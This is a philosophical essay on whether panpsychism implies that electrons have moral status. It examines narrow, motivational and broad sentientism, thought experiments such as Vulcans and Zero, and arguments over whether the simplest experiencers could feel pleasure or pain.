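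The reductio is easily confused with another moral argument against panpsychism, because both use the word "panmoralism". Steinebrunner uses it for the claim that everything has moral status. Blaesi (2021), in *The moral parody argument against panpsychism*, uses it for a theory about the nature of morality, according to which moral facts derive from basic normative properties of fundamental things, much as panpsychists think our consciousness derives from the consciousness of those things. Blaesi argues that an important line of reasoning for panpsychism would support this theory equally well, and that since the theory has serious problems, the reasoning must be flawed.

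This parodies an argument *for* panpsychism, and it doesn't assume that conscious things matter. Blaesi doubts that one can easily get from conscious particles to particles with normative properties. Perhaps only some kinds of experience matter morally. And even if a particle's experience were good or bad, it wouldn't follow that the particle itself was. The second doubt is also relevant to the reductio, because it means a defender of broad sentientism has to explain how an experience gives moral status to whoever has it.

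Gough (2024), in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, offers a more principled reason for letting ethics bear on which things are conscious. He proposes that a being's moral status partly determines whether it is conscious, whereas most philosophers who connect the two think that a being matters because it is conscious. On his view, everything conscious has moral status, but some things have moral status without being conscious. He thinks this is true of people in comas and may well be true of rainforests.

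Gough's main evidence is the scientific debate about pain in fish. Both sides largely agree about what fish do, but disagree about whether any of it amounts to pain. Injured fish avoid the source of the damage, respond to painkillers, change their behaviour over the long term, and will accept a disadvantage to get a painkiller. Some researchers say they chose their criteria to reflect the function of pain, which is to avoid damage. Gough points out that accepting a disadvantage to get a painkiller does nothing to avoid damage, and may even get in the way. It makes sense as a test only if the researchers are looking for a state that is bad for the fish. He infers that moral considerations are already helping to settle what counts as conscious.

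Moral facts could help determine what is conscious in two ways. Having moral status could be part of what makes a particular fish conscious. Or moral facts could fix the criteria for consciousness, while the criteria concern only things like brains and behaviour. Gough illustrates the second way with teapots. An object is a teapot because of its shape, size and resistance to heat, but those features count because of how people make tea. He doesn't choose between the two ways.

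The proposal also helps answer an argument for panpsychism by Philip Goff. Goff thinks there can't be borderline cases of consciousness. So if embryos aren't conscious and babies are, there must be a precise moment when consciousness begins, yet no tiny change in a growing embryo seems important enough to make the difference. Panpsychists avoid the problem because they think consciousness was there all along. Gough replies that many people think moral concepts are sharp too, so consciousness could get its sharp boundary from them. He admits that other philosophers think moral concepts can be vague. Even if they are sharp, this doesn't seem to help much, because it's no easier to find the precise moment when a growing embryo acquires moral status.

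The evidence from fish is open to a simpler explanation. Pain feels bad, so researchers looking for it in a fish will look for signs that the fish is in a bad state. A toxicologist testing whether a powder is poisonous also looks for signs of harm, but the wrongness of poisoning people doesn't help make the powder what it is. The researchers' choice of tests shows that they are looking for something that matters, but not that mattering is part of what makes the state conscious.

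If Gough is right, a critic could add that electrons have no moral status and conclude that they aren't conscious. But this depends on what moral status means, and Gough uses the term in a weak sense. He considers a "passive perceiver", a being with rich perceptual experience but no interests and no pleasant or unpleasant feelings. He agrees that such a being makes no demands on us. He says it still has moral status because if it did have an unpleasant experience, that experience would matter directly, which isn't true of any state of an unconscious thing. An electron could have moral status in this sense without making demands on anyone, and that doesn't seem absurd.

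## Requiring pleasure, pain or motivation, not bare experience

The reductio assumes that whatever is conscious has moral status. Many philosophers rejected that assumption for reasons unrelated to panpsychism. Bentham and Singer, for example, based moral status on the capacity to suffer. On narrow sentientism, the modern version of their view, a panpsychist can say that electrons are conscious but, if their experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, have no moral status. She can also distinguish the squirrel from the acorn by the squirrel's capacity for pain.

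The most common reply to the argument from widespread consciousness is that moral status requires pleasure, pain or motivation, not just bare experience. This reply assumes that electrons feel no pleasure or pain, which some panpsychists doubt. It also assumes that bare experience isn't enough for moral status, which philosophers dispute for reasons unrelated to panpsychism.

### Why bare experience might not be enough

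In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies defends the narrow view. One of his examples, which Chalmers discusses, is a blob on the ocean floor that has occasional experiences of brightness and no other mental life. Smithies judges that the blob clearly has no moral status, because it has no interests and nobody can make its life go better or worse. Kagan imagines a creature that occasionally experiences blue and nothing else, and suspects that mere sentience may not be enough for moral status.

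Defenders of the narrow view can also explain why pleasure and pain are special. Shepherd points out in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies* that how good or bad these experiences are seems to be part of how they feel. Anyone who has had a toothache knows what is bad about it, but a glimpse of brightness has no comparable goodness or badness.

A second explanation appeals to the philosopher Peter Railton's "resonance constraint". Railton thought that what is good for someone must have some connection with what they would find compelling or attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. The blob is completely indifferent to brightness, so it's hard to see how brightness could be good for it.

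Chalmers isn't much inclined to accept the constraint. He adds that if the blob were rational enough, it would find its experience attractive. Railton's wording leaves room for this reply, but a blob that could reason would be so unlike the original that what it found attractive would be poor evidence of what is good for the original.

### Vulcans

Chalmers nevertheless thinks that narrow sentientism is "near-obviously false". His main argument, from his book *Reality+* (2022), uses beings he calls Vulcans, after the *Star Trek* species that has learned to control its feelings. Chalmers's Vulcans have no feelings at all. They see, think and act, and may want to advance science, raise a family or make money, but success gives them no pleasure and failure doesn't disappoint them. Narrow sentientism implies that they have no moral status.

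Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work. In *Reality+* he also says that it would be wrong to kill a planet of Vulcans to save one ordinary human. In his later article he goes further and claims that a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's. He wouldn't want to become a Vulcan, because he thinks their experience is greatly impoverished, but a person can dread a way of life and still think that those who live it matter.

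Chalmers turns this intuition into an argument by imagining people whose joys and sorrows are all extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it seems odd that they would lose all moral status if they lost that last trace of feeling. If they matter only a fraction as much, then real people with flat emotions presumably matter less than excitable people, which Chalmers also finds monstrous.

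The second half of this argument is strong. The first half is weaker, because any view on which moral status begins somewhere will make a great deal depend on a small difference. Chalmers himself is attracted to the view that conscious thought brings full moral status. On that view, a creature with the faintest flicker of conscious thought would matter as much as a human, while an otherwise similar creature without the flicker would matter less. (He allows that he may have to add further conditions.)

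Smithies finds the Vulcan cases intuitively persuasive but doesn't trust that intuition, partly because Vulcans are hard to imagine properly. He describes an injured motorcyclist whose anaesthetic blocks all sensation but who is still pleased to have survived. A Vulcan can't be pleased even in this way. Smithies also thinks that wanting something involves feeling pleased at the thought of having it. So anyone who pictures a Vulcan as a reserved scientist quietly hoping that her experiment will work is picturing someone with feelings.

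He also thinks that Chalmers's cases fail to separate moral status from moral significance. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a valuable painting to shorten a commute, although on his view neither has moral status. They matter because conscious beings value them, and Vulcans might matter in the same way. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan would be just about as bad even if we stipulated that its death affected nobody else. This seems a good answer to the comparison with rainforests, but it doesn't address the worry that we are picturing the wrong creature.

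The dispute then depends on whether Vulcans can really want anything. Chalmers cites neuroscientists who argue that the brain has separate systems for wanting and liking, and that either can operate without the other. He also notes that people are motivated to do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. That makes motivation without feeling quite plausible. It's less clear that a Vulcan benefits when it gets what it wants. The philosopher David DeGrazia imagines angels who have no feelings and who aim to do what is right simply because it is right. He thinks they have nothing at stake, since they don't care emotionally whether they succeed. Shepherd finds both this judgement and Chalmers's opposite judgement about Vulcans somewhat compelling.

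Even if Chalmers is right about Vulcans, his example gives little support to the idea that electrons have moral status. It would show that a being can matter without pleasure or pain, but Vulcans still have beliefs, projects and a rich conscious life. Chalmers himself thinks that they matter because of their conscious thought and agency. Someone could agree with everything he says about Vulcans and still think that the blob has no moral status.

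### Motivation as a middle position

Luke Roelofs has proposed motivational sentientism as a position that includes Vulcans and excludes blobs. Shepherd sets out the argument in three premises:

1. A being has moral status if and only if it has morally significant interests.
2. A being's interests must be able to motivate it.
3. The sort of motivation involved in having interests requires phenomenal consciousness.

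Roelofs concludes that a being has moral status if and only if it can have conscious states that motivate it. The second premise is a version of the resonance constraint that doesn't require feelings. Vulcans satisfy it because they value things and pursue them.

An electron seems to fail this test, although on Russellian panpsychism its experience plays the role of charge, and so is part of what makes it move away from other electrons. That experience probably doesn't motivate the electron in Roelofs's sense, because a motivating state has to present its subject with a reason to act, which is more than making it move. Warren Quinn imagined a man, Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds, though not to hear the news or because he enjoys it. Smithies, following Quinn, says that Radioman has no good reason to do this and doesn't really desire it. If so, an electron with a brute tendency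 to move has no reasons either. But Chalmers is inclined to say that Radioman does want to turn on radios, and that this gives him at least some reason to do it. If Chalmers is right, motivation may require very little, and it becomes harder to say exactly why an electron doesn't have it.

Chalmers worries that motivational sentientism still excludes too much. He imagines pure thinkers, who have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics or philosophy but no sensations, feelings or motivation to act. He thinks killing one would be very seriously wrong. A defender of Roelofs can reply that a mind absorbed in mathematics presumably wants to think about mathematics. Chalmers can then imagine a being whose thoughts occur without any desire to think them, but he concedes that such a being is less clearly possible.

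If the blob doesn't matter, Chalmers would fall back on the view that a being has moral status if it has conscious feelings, conscious thoughts or conscious agency. He would prefer this to going back to requiring pleasure or pain. The table compares this fallback view with the three versions of sentientism.

| Being | Narrow | Motivational | Chalmers's fallback | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
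| Vulcan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thinker with no motivation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blob that experiences only brightness | No | No | No | Yes |
| Zombie | No | No | No | No |

A panpsychist who wants to deny electrons moral status can therefore choose among several views. Roelofs and Kuske add that someone might instead require some form of conscious knowledge, or enough unity to count as a self. Each view allows electrons to be conscious without having moral status, though none by itself settles whether electrons meet its requirement.

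Shepherd challenges the motivational view by asking why the motivation has to be conscious, since zombies also make plans and act on them. Roelofs answers that empathising with a zombie is a mistake, because zombies claim to have feelings that they don't have. Shepherd then imagines a zombie Vulcan that has no illusions about itself and asks us to respect its goals and plans, not its feelings. He can't find a good reason why we would owe empathy to a conscious Vulcan but not to this one.

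Intuitions about such cases conflict sharply. Kagan has no doubt that it would be wrong for a scientist to dissect a small non-conscious robot while its robot mother begs him to stop. The philosopher of mind Uriah Kriegel thinks one would have to be seriously confused to believe that rearranging metal plates harms them. Shepherd thinks that reasonable people can accept the narrow view, the broad view or the view that consciousness isn't necessary. His challenge is still awkward for Roelofs, who needs to explain why Vulcans' consciousness makes any difference if having goals is what makes them matter.

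### The case for bare experience

Smithies attributes to *Reality+* the view that every conscious being, even the simplest, has moral status. Chalmers now says that his discussion there wavered between this claim and the weaker claim that *only* conscious beings have moral status, partly because he was unsure about cases like the blob. He still is. He is reasonably confident that conscious thought and conscious agency are each enough for moral status. He is only "somewhat inclined" to say that sensory experience is enough, and then only for partial moral status, which matters less than a human's. He thinks any experience may acquaint its subject with something, and so bring a little meaning with it.

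Shepherd doubts that acquaintance is enough by itself, because many experiences, such as feeling a slight breeze on one's arm, seem morally unimportant. Adding more of them might not help, since if one flash of brightness has no value, it's not obvious why many different flashes would. He imagines a mind that has only vivid, varied perceptions and does nothing with them. It might be beautiful in a way, but he doesn't think it has interests any more than a plant does.

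*Reality+* offers a more ambitious explanation, that consciousness is valuable and is the ground of all other value. If the blob's consciousness is good for it, then the blob has something to lose. Smithies objects that a thing can be valuable without being good *for* anyone. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that a beautiful world would be better than a heap of filth even if nobody ever saw either. Smithies can similarly accept that a universe is better for containing experience. But if a universe's only inhabitant is always in pain, being conscious is very unlucky for that creature, even if it may be wonderful that consciousness exists there. This objection seems right, so the blob's defender needs either to find something that is good for the blob or to explain how the blob could matter if nothing is good for it.

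Gottlieb and Fischer try the first route with a being called Grey, whose only possible experience is of a static, uniform grey field. They assume that every welfare subject has moral status and ask whether Grey is one. He seems not to be, since his experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant and he can't have any other. But on an objective list theory of welfare, some things are good for you whether or not you enjoy them, and knowledge is usually on the list. Some philosophers also think that having an experience is itself a kind of knowledge, because someone who sees grey is thereby directly acquainted with it. If both views are correct, Grey has something good in his life after all, and electrons might have the same good. (Gottlieb and Fischer see no reason to think that electrons have only one kind of experience, so an electron's life might be less monotonous than Grey's.)

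They acknowledge that other combinations of views would exclude Grey, and this one looks rather strained. Philosophers who put knowledge on the list usually mean something like understanding how the world works. Smithies doubts that even knowing trivia is good for a person unless it satisfies curiosity or some other desire, and Grey has no curiosity. If knowing what one shade looks like is still good for him, it is only very slightly good.

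### Zero, Happy and Balanced

Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, takes the second route. Lee's "phenomenal theory" holds that consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, meaning the kind of thing that can have a welfare level at all. Any amount of consciousness is enough. Lee separates this from the question of what makes a being better or worse off, so the theory doesn't require consciousness itself to be good for anyone, and Lee doubts that it is.

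One of Lee's reasons is that certain questions make sense only about conscious beings. It's odd to ask whether your houseplant has a life worth living, or whether you are doing better than McDonald's. Another is that things can go well or badly *for* someone only if there is a someone, which seems to require a point of view.

The hard case for this theory is a being Lee calls Zero. Like Grey, Zero can experience only grey, and the experience feels neither good nor bad. Lee also stipulates that Zero can't have knowledge, desires or anything else that might be good or bad for it. According to the phenomenal theory, Zero is still a welfare subject, but many people will think it obviously isn't.

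Lee replies that Zero has a welfare level, and that the level is zero. A photon can't have positive or negative charge, but it still has a charge value, which is zero. The number three has no charge value at all. Some quantities don't allow this distinction, since having zero children is the same as not having any. Lee argues that welfare is more like charge. We can ask how good Zero's life is, and a sensible answer is that it is neither good nor bad, worse than a life in paradise and better than a life in hell.

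Lee answers two objections to counting Zero as a welfare subject. The first is that Zero can't become better or worse off. Lee replies with Happy, whose only possible experience is a single unchanging state of pleasure. Happy can't become better or worse off either, yet is clearly doing well. The second objection is that a being whose welfare *must* be zero doesn't have any welfare. Lee replies with Balanced, whose only possible experience combines pleasure and pain that exactly cancel out. Balanced is still a welfare subject, even though its welfare is always zero.

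These are good answers to those two objections, but a critic can raise a third. Happy has something good in its life, and Balanced has something good and something bad, but Zero has neither. The critic can say that Zero is disqualified by this lack, rather than by its inability to change or its total.

Lee's best response is to imagine a line of beings. It starts with beings like Happy and runs through ever weaker pleasures to Zero in the middle, then through ever stronger pains to the other end. All the others are welfare subjects, so excluding Zero would leave an unexplained gap. But gradual changes sometimes end in absence, as when someone dims a lamp until it goes out. Lee can point out that Zero is still having an experience, so something continues through the middle. The critic will say that experience isn't what made the others welfare subjects, and the line of beings can't show which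 of them is right.

The comparison with hell doesn't settle it either. Most people would also prefer a permanent coma to hell, but few would conclude that someone in a permanent coma has a life that goes neither well nor badly. Lee doesn't claim that Zero is an obvious case. Lee says, in David Lewis's phrase, that the "spoils go to the victor", meaning that we should accept whatever follows from the theory that does best on clearer cases. But narrow sentientism also gives the right answers about dogs, people and stones. Vulcans may count against it, but not against motivational sentientism.

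A better argument for bare experience comes from *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*. Suppose you can either install a module in a non-conscious robot that would give it a wide range of mostly pleasant experiences, or give a therapy with the same result to a being that is already conscious but has nothing good or bad in its life. Passing over the conscious being seems unfair to it, but the robot isn't yet anyone you could be unfair to. Both are equally far from feeling pleasure, so a remote capacity for pleasure can't explain the difference, but consciousness can.

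The same article also questions what "capacity" means in the definition of narrow sentientism. In its example, El must stay awake during an operation. Doctors could either give her a drug that switches off the parts of her brain that make experiences pleasant or unpleasant, or remove those parts and put them back afterwards. Her experience would be the same either way. If moral status requires having the right parts in place, she would keep it with the drug but lose it when the parts were removed, which is hard to believe.

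The cases of El and the being that needs therapy make it very plausible that someone can matter while nothing feels good or bad to them. But both of them can later be better off, and it's much less clear that the blob could be. If scientists gave the blob thoughts, pleasures and a sense of humour, they might have replaced it with someone else. It's also hard to imagine any therapy for an electron after which it would still be an electron.

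### Moral status with nothing at stake

In a footnote, Lee considers the worry that the phenomenal theory and panpsychism together count far too many things as welfare subjects. Lee suggests that anyone already sympathetic to both views can give the same answer as in the case of Zero. If an electron's experience is never good or bad for it, the electron is a welfare subject whose welfare is zero. This answer also reduces the conflict with the common opinion that quarks have no interests, since arguably nothing is in a quark's interest if nothing could make it better or worse off.

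But an electron like this would have moral status even though nobody could benefit or harm it, whether by pleasing it, hurting it or frustrating its plans. Even destroying it would deprive it of nothing, because its experiences would be worth nothing to it. The reason for attributing moral status matters, though. If consciousness is itself good for whoever has it, as *Reality+* suggests, or if merely seeing grey is a valuable kind of knowledge, then ending a simple being's experience does deprive it of something. Lee's defence avoids this consequence because it doesn't require anything to be good for Zero.

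Narrow and broad sentientists would then disagree about whether the electron has moral status while agreeing that no act could benefit or harm it. Singer wrote of beings that can neither suffer nor enjoy anything that "there is nothing to be taken into account", and Lee's view implies much the same about the electron's welfare. It may be unclear what moral status amounts to here, since it was supposed to mean mattering in moral decisions. A defender of Lee could say, much as Gough does about the passive perceiver, that the electron's welfare would count if it were ever anything but zero. A critic will answer that a stone's welfare would count too, if the stone had any. The defender's best reply is that the stone, unlike the electron, would first have to become a subject.

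## Whether the simplest experiencers could feel pleasure or pain

An electron may have nothing at stake if its experiences never feel good or bad, but perhaps they do. Narrow sentientism, which restricts moral status to beings that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, helps the panpsychist only if electrons can't have such experiences. If an electron can feel even faint displeasure, it has moral status on the narrow view as well as the broad one. It also has moral status on the motivational view if displeasure gives whoever feels it a reason to get away from its cause.

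Even if panpsychism is true and electrons are conscious, they might not feel pleasure or pain. Gottlieb and Fischer point out that blind people are conscious without having visual experiences, so a being can be conscious but lack whole kinds of experience.

### From a broken bone to an electron

Roelofs and Kuske call the main argument for micro-valence the "genetic argument", because it concerns where human pleasure and pain come from. It can be put like this:

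1. Some human experiences are unpleasant.
2. If panpsychism is true, human experiences follow, without any gap, from the experiences of fundamental things and the way those things are arranged.
3. No arrangement of experiences that lack valence would add up to an unpleasant one.
4. So if panpsychism is true, some fundamental things have experiences with valence.

"Without any gap" means that someone who knew everything about the simple experiences and their arrangement could work out, just by thinking, what the human being feels. Panpsychists have a special reason to want this, because they object to physicalism on the grounds that nobody could work out from the physical facts alone that a brain feels anything. If their own view left a similar gap, it would face the same objection.

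Gottlieb and Fischer support the argument with two constraints from the philosopher Pat Lewtas, who has tried to work out what it is like to be a quark. First, panpsychists shouldn't attribute more complex experiences to fundamental things than are needed to explain ours. Second, the explanation shouldn't have gaps. Suppose Jane watches a sunset and sees stripes of pink and yellow. The first constraint is a reason not to think that electrons have experiences as complex as hers. But if an electron's experience were too unlike Jane's, nobody could derive hers from it, so the second constraint limits how simple the panpsychist can take the electron's experience to be.

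Suppose Jane falls down a flight of stairs and breaks her leg. Her pain throbs and seems to be in her leg, and her electrons needn't feel anything that complex. But Gottlieb and Fischer don't see how anyone could derive the unpleasantness of her pain from experiences that weren't unpleasant at all. They cautiously conclude that if Russellian panpsychism were true, electrons would plausibly have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, or at least that it isn't clear they would lack them.

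They also cite the philosopher Itay Shani, who argues that affective experiences, such as pleasure and displeasure, are more basic than experiences of colour. Philosophers usually think of a colour when they try to imagine the simplest possible experience. Lewtas, for example, suggests that being a quark might be like an experience of pure red, with no shape, edges or red object, according to Conscious Entities' *Quark consciousness* (2013), a blog post on his work. If Shani is right, valence is the first thing we should expect to find in a very simple experiencer.

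*Continuous Organismic Sentience* describes a group of researchers who also hold that conscious experience is fundamentally affective. They connect affect with the way a living body monitors itself and keeps its internal conditions, such as its temperature, within safe limits. An electron has no internal conditions to regulate, so their reasoning doesn't extend to it. Affect could therefore be the most basic part of an animal's experience and still be absent from anything simpler than an organism.

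### Does pain need painful ingredients?

The premise most open to doubt is that neutral experiences could never add up to an unpleasant one. Roelofs and Kuske think it conceivable that valence arises when elements without valence blend or combine in a particular way. Those elements might still be somewhat like valence. In his later work, for example, Freud described raw "instinctive excitations" that the mind has to "bind" before the drive for pleasure can govern them. Something of this general kind might be true even if Freud's psychology is wrong.

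Some kinds of experience come from other kinds. Vinding's *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent* gives the example of wanting to go to a Taylor Swift concert in order to share it with one's Instagram followers. There is something it is like to want this, but no panpsychist thinks that electrons want it even slightly. Vinding thinks suffering is similar, because in animals it also seems to depend on specific and complex brain structures.

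A defender of micro-valence can reply that the wish to go to the concert has parts, such as mental images, thoughts about other people and a feeling of wanting. The awfulness of a broken leg doesn't seem to have parts, but an experience could have parts without seeming to. Lewtas hopes that the experience of orange will turn out to consist of red and yellow experiences, since otherwise his list of basic experiences would be very long. Conscious Entities objects that an experience of orange is just an experience of orange, and that the facts about mixing paint are irrelevant. Defenders of micro-valence similarly need to claim that unpleasantness has no parts, and it's hard to see how they could prove it.

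Russellian panpsychists have another reason to be wary of the premise. Lewtas (2017) argues in *Building minds* that their view supplies only a few basic kinds of experience, one for each basic physical property, such as mass or charge. All the colours, smells, moods and aches in human life would have to come from these few. If they can, then most human experiences come from ingredients quite unlike them, and pain could too. If they can't, Russellian panpsychism has a problem unrelated to ethics. Lewtas thinks the problem is real, and prefers a version of panpsychism on which a particle's experiences are separate from its physical properties. A Russellian could say instead that valence is among the few basic kinds, but would then need a reason to choose valence rather than redness or the smell of garlic, which Shani's claim might provide.

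Vinding also argues more directly from people with genetic conditions that seem to leave them unable to feel pain or to suffer. Their brains contain the same kinds of particles as anyone else's, so whatever those particles do can't be enough for suffering. Vinding adds that even if some hidden part of their brains were suffering, countless particles would still be involved in the experiences they report, which are free of suffering.

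The panpsychist can answer that a contented person might consist of miserable electrons, just as a cheerful-looking crowd might contain miserable people. This is a fair reply, but if the electrons' misery makes no difference to how the whole person feels, it's unclear how their misery could explain Jane's pain.

A better answer compares experience to a television screen. The same dots can show a red sunset or a green forest, depending on which of them light up, but grey dots can show neither. Perhaps fundamental things similarly supply both pleasant and unpleasant ingredients, which cancel out in a calm brain but not in Jane's. That seems possible, but since all electrons are alike, the difference between agony and bliss would then depend entirely on how the brain arranges its ingredients. Anyone who accepts this can't easily be certain that arrangement couldn't also produce valence from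 neutral ingredients.

### What an electron's behaviour could tell us

We usually judge whether an animal is in pain by its behaviour. Roelofs and Kuske note that many panpsychists believe that what a system does corresponds regularly to what it feels, even though they deny that behaviour or function explains consciousness. These panpsychists can use the same method to ask whether electrons behave as if they felt pleasure or pain.

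Brian Tomasik thinks that the simplest experiencers do feel pleasure or pain in a very crude sense. His essay *Is there suffering in fundamental physics*, on the website Reducing Suffering, discusses nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli. If this only means noticing a stimulus and avoiding it, he argues, then electrons do it whenever they repel each other. Particles that carry the electromagnetic force bring an electron "information" about another electron nearby, and it moves away. He compares two protons pushing each other apart with a hand jerking back from a hot stove, since at the most abstract level both withdraw under a certain condition.

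Tomasik thinks that suffering, like consciousness, comes in degrees and has no clear starting point, so that very simple systems have a trace of it. This reasoning doesn't rely on the Russellian argument, and he accepts that it leads to what he calls "pansufferingism" and even "panbeautyism".

The comparison with the stove is of limited help, because "under a certain condition, withdraw" also fits cases where nobody is in pain. Someone with a severed spinal cord, for example, may pull a foot back from a pin without feeling it. Tomasik expects the objection that the reflex is unconscious. He replies that the burn becomes more conscious when it has many further effects in the brain, and that a collision between protons could also have many effects on its surroundings, including lasting traces that physicists might read. But lasting traces, such as footprints in wet cement, don't seem to make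 it any more likely that the thing bearing them is in pain.

Roelofs and Kuske raise a different difficulty, which they call the symmetry argument. A particle's behaviour gives no reason to attribute pleasure to it rather than pain. An electron moving away from another electron might be escaping the pain of being close, seeking the pleasure of being further away, or enjoying the push. When the forces on a particle balance and it stops accelerating, it might be blissful or deeply frustrated. Tomasik himself doubts whether repulsion and attraction differ morally, and suggests that any net force might be a sign that a particle is dissatisfied with its present state, but it could just as well be a sign of pleasure.

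If the genetic argument works, electrons feel something good or bad, but we can't tell which. Roelofs and Kuske think that if it doesn't work, the symmetry is some evidence that electrons feel neither, because their behaviour is too simple to fit the pattern of either pleasure or displeasure.

The symmetry alone can't show that an electron feels no pleasure or pain. Not knowing whether a coin under a cup landed heads or tails is no reason to think the cup is empty. But we already had a reason to believe in the coin. Without the genetic argument, nothing about an electron gives us a similar reason to believe in its pleasures and pains. Lewtas's demand for simplicity then favours leaving them out.

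Russellian panpsychists have a further reason to doubt that electrons move in order to feel better. Lewtas thinks a basic thing has its basic experiences all the time. As Conscious Entities explains, a thing without parts has nothing inside it to rearrange, so only its relations to other things can change. An electron's charge is the same whether or not another electron is nearby. If its experience is what that charge is in itself, the experience is presumably the same too, and the electron feels no better after moving away. To defend Tomasik's reading, a Russellian would have to find valence in something that does change, such as the electron's acceleration, but acceleration is harder to treat as part of the electron's intrinsic nature.

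### Cells, plants and brains

If electrons don't have valence, it must begin somewhere else, and several philosophers and scientists think it begins with life. Freya Mathews's contrast between organisms and missiles is one argument for this. František Baluška and Arthur Reber suggest that even a single cell can "subjectively evaluate the beneficial or injurious nature of objects it encounters". Philip Goff suggests that we can see a plant's movement towards the light as expressing "its own desire and conscious drive for life".

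These proposals have one clear advantage over Tomasik's. Unlike an electron, a bacterium or an oak can be healthy, diseased or injured, so we have some idea of what is good for it before we ask what it feels. If an oak feels anything bad, an infection is a much more likely cause than sunlight.

But something can be good or bad for an organism without feeling good or bad to it. Roelofs and Kuske observe that human beings' conscious feelings often don't match their biological goals. Tissue damage hurts because of the brain activity it usually causes, so an anaesthetic that blocks this activity removes the pain while the damage remains. Contraception defeats the biological goal of reproduction, but it can be wonderful for the people who use it.

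*Could all life be sentient* (2025) examines the question on the "enactive" view, according to which living things create values for themselves and act on them. Few starting points are more favourable to the claim that bacteria have feelings. Even so, the article finds a gap between responding to things according to their value and feeling pleasure or displeasure. It also finds the case for restricting sentience to animals inconclusive.

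The symmetry argument also applies to simple organisms. A bacterium that swims towards sugar might be relieving something like hunger or pursuing something like a sweet taste. Roelofs and Kuske suggest that we have a better basis for telling pleasure from displeasure when a system integrates several drives and trades them off against one another, as brains do. They don't explain why, but the bumblebees that tolerate a hot feeder to get sweeter sugar solution show how it might work. If a bee flies off as soon as a feeder heats up and settles once it has got away, it behaves as if it has got rid of something. If a comfortable bee leaves a safe perch and crosses a hot surface to reach the sugar, it behaves as if it is after something, and the amount of heat it will tolerate is a rough measure of how much it wants the sugar. With several drives, we can compare how an animal behaves when it escapes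 something bad, when it obtains something good and when it is at rest, but we can't make that comparison for an electron.

Merely combining influences, as an electron does, isn't evidence of valence. Tomasik notes that even a metal ball "integrates" all the forces acting on it and moves in the direction of their sum. The ball's acceleration depends only on those forces and its mass, but what a bee does also depends on how hungry it is and what it remembers about the feeders. An animal's ability to weigh the same stimulus differently as its needs change seems to be the relevant evidence.

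### Morozov's dilemma

A panpsychist could therefore hold that electrons are conscious but that pleasure and pain begin with nervous systems. Morozov thinks this reply undermines the case for panpsychism. He asks whether the unpleasantness of pain is reducible, meaning fully explainable in terms of something simpler. If it is, he says, panpsychists have no advantage over reductive physicalists, who explain experience that way too. If it isn't, it is either fundamental or emergent. If it is fundamental, simple physical things have it, and the moral problem returns. If it is emergent, it first appears in complex creatures and nothing simpler explains it, which is the sort of leap many people became panpsychists to avoid.

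Assigning valence to some other particle doesn't solve the panpsychist's problem. Lewtas notes that quarks could be conscious even if electrons aren't. But every pebble contains quarks, and whatever particle explains Jane's pain has to be common enough to be in her brain.

A panpsychist might accept that valence is emergent. Morozov mentions that the philosopher Godehard Brüntrup distinguishes strong from "superstrong" emergence to show that panpsychists can accept some emergence without losing their motive for panpsychism. Very roughly, getting a new kind of experience from other experiences is a smaller leap than getting experience from things that have none. That seems right, but it's still a leap, and panpsychists such as Lewtas, who reject every kind of emergence, can't make it.

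The claim that valence is reducible looks more promising, because Morozov moves too quickly from reducing valence to reducing experience. Physicalists have to explain experience in terms of things that involve no experience, whereas a panpsychist who reduces valence only has to explain unpleasant experiences in terms of neutral ones. In Lewtas's version of panpsychism, complex experience reduces to basic experience, and basic experience reduces to nothing else. He compares this with cooking, where the meal is different from its ingredients but nothing over and above them. In the same way, an experience could be unpleasant even though the basic experiences that make it up are neutral.

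The zombie argument doesn't rule this out. If we can conceive of a physical duplicate of Jane with no experience, that may show that her experience doesn't follow from the physical facts, but it leaves open whether her pain follows from her neutral experiences and their arrangement. A critic can revise the argument by imagining a second Jane who has all the same neutral experiences, arranged in the same way, but isn't in pain. The panpsychist can reply that nobody knows what these neutral experiences are like, so nobody can say what follows from them.

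Physicalists often say much the same about the brain. Panpsychists usually reject this because they think that physics describes only structure and relations, and that learning more about these would only reveal further structure and relations. There's no similar reason to think that we could never learn about unpleasant experience from a full understanding of neutral experience. So a panpsychist can consistently treat valence as reducible and experience as irreducible. But nobody has shown how to reduce valence, so a panpsychist who relies on this view is betting that it can be done.

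Existing theories offer another way to reduce valence. Gottlieb and Fischer mention Chris Heathwood, who explains a sensation's unpleasantness by its subject's desires about it, and Colin Klein, who explains the painfulness of pain as a kind of inner command. They doubt that panpsychists would want such theories, because panpsychism gets much of its appeal from the failure of reductive accounts of experience. But a panpsychist could accept half of Heathwood's view and say that the throbbing in Jane's leg is irreducibly experiential, but is unpleasant because Jane wants it to stop. If wanting depends on how a complex mind is organised, then electrons have no desires, and on this view none of their experiences would be unpleasant.

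This proposal is coherent, but it fits poorly with one of the main reasons for basing moral status on experience. Piotr's nightly agony seemed bad because of how it felt. If its unpleasantness consists partly in a desire, and the desire is only a feature of how his mind works, then his nights are terrible partly because of something other than feeling. A critic could add that a zombie might have the same desire. If the panpsychist answers that the desire must itself be conscious, she has to explain where conscious desire comes from, and the genetic argument then applies to desire as it did to pain.

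### Qualities that nobody feels

Panpsychists who don't like any of these options can adopt panprotopsychism instead. On one version, panqualityism, qualities such as the sharpness of a pain exist in matter even if no one has ever experienced them.

Panqualityism implies that electrons have no moral status, and it may also avoid the dilemma, as Morozov recognises. If painful qualities are fundamental, they don't have to emerge from anything, and nothing at the fundamental level is in pain because nothing there feels them. Sam Coleman, who defends panqualityism in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, thinks it also avoids the panpsychist's problem of combining small subjects into a large one, because on this view there are no small subjects.

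Panqualityists still have to explain how anyone becomes aware of the qualities. In *First-Order Representationalist Panqualityism*, Rosenberg contrasts two accounts. Coleman's "quotational" account draws on the theory that a mental state is conscious when the mind has a further, higher-order state about it. Roughly, the higher-order state includes the quality itself and displays it, as quotation marks display the word between them. Rosenberg prefers a simpler account, on which awareness consists in representation and needs no higher-order states.

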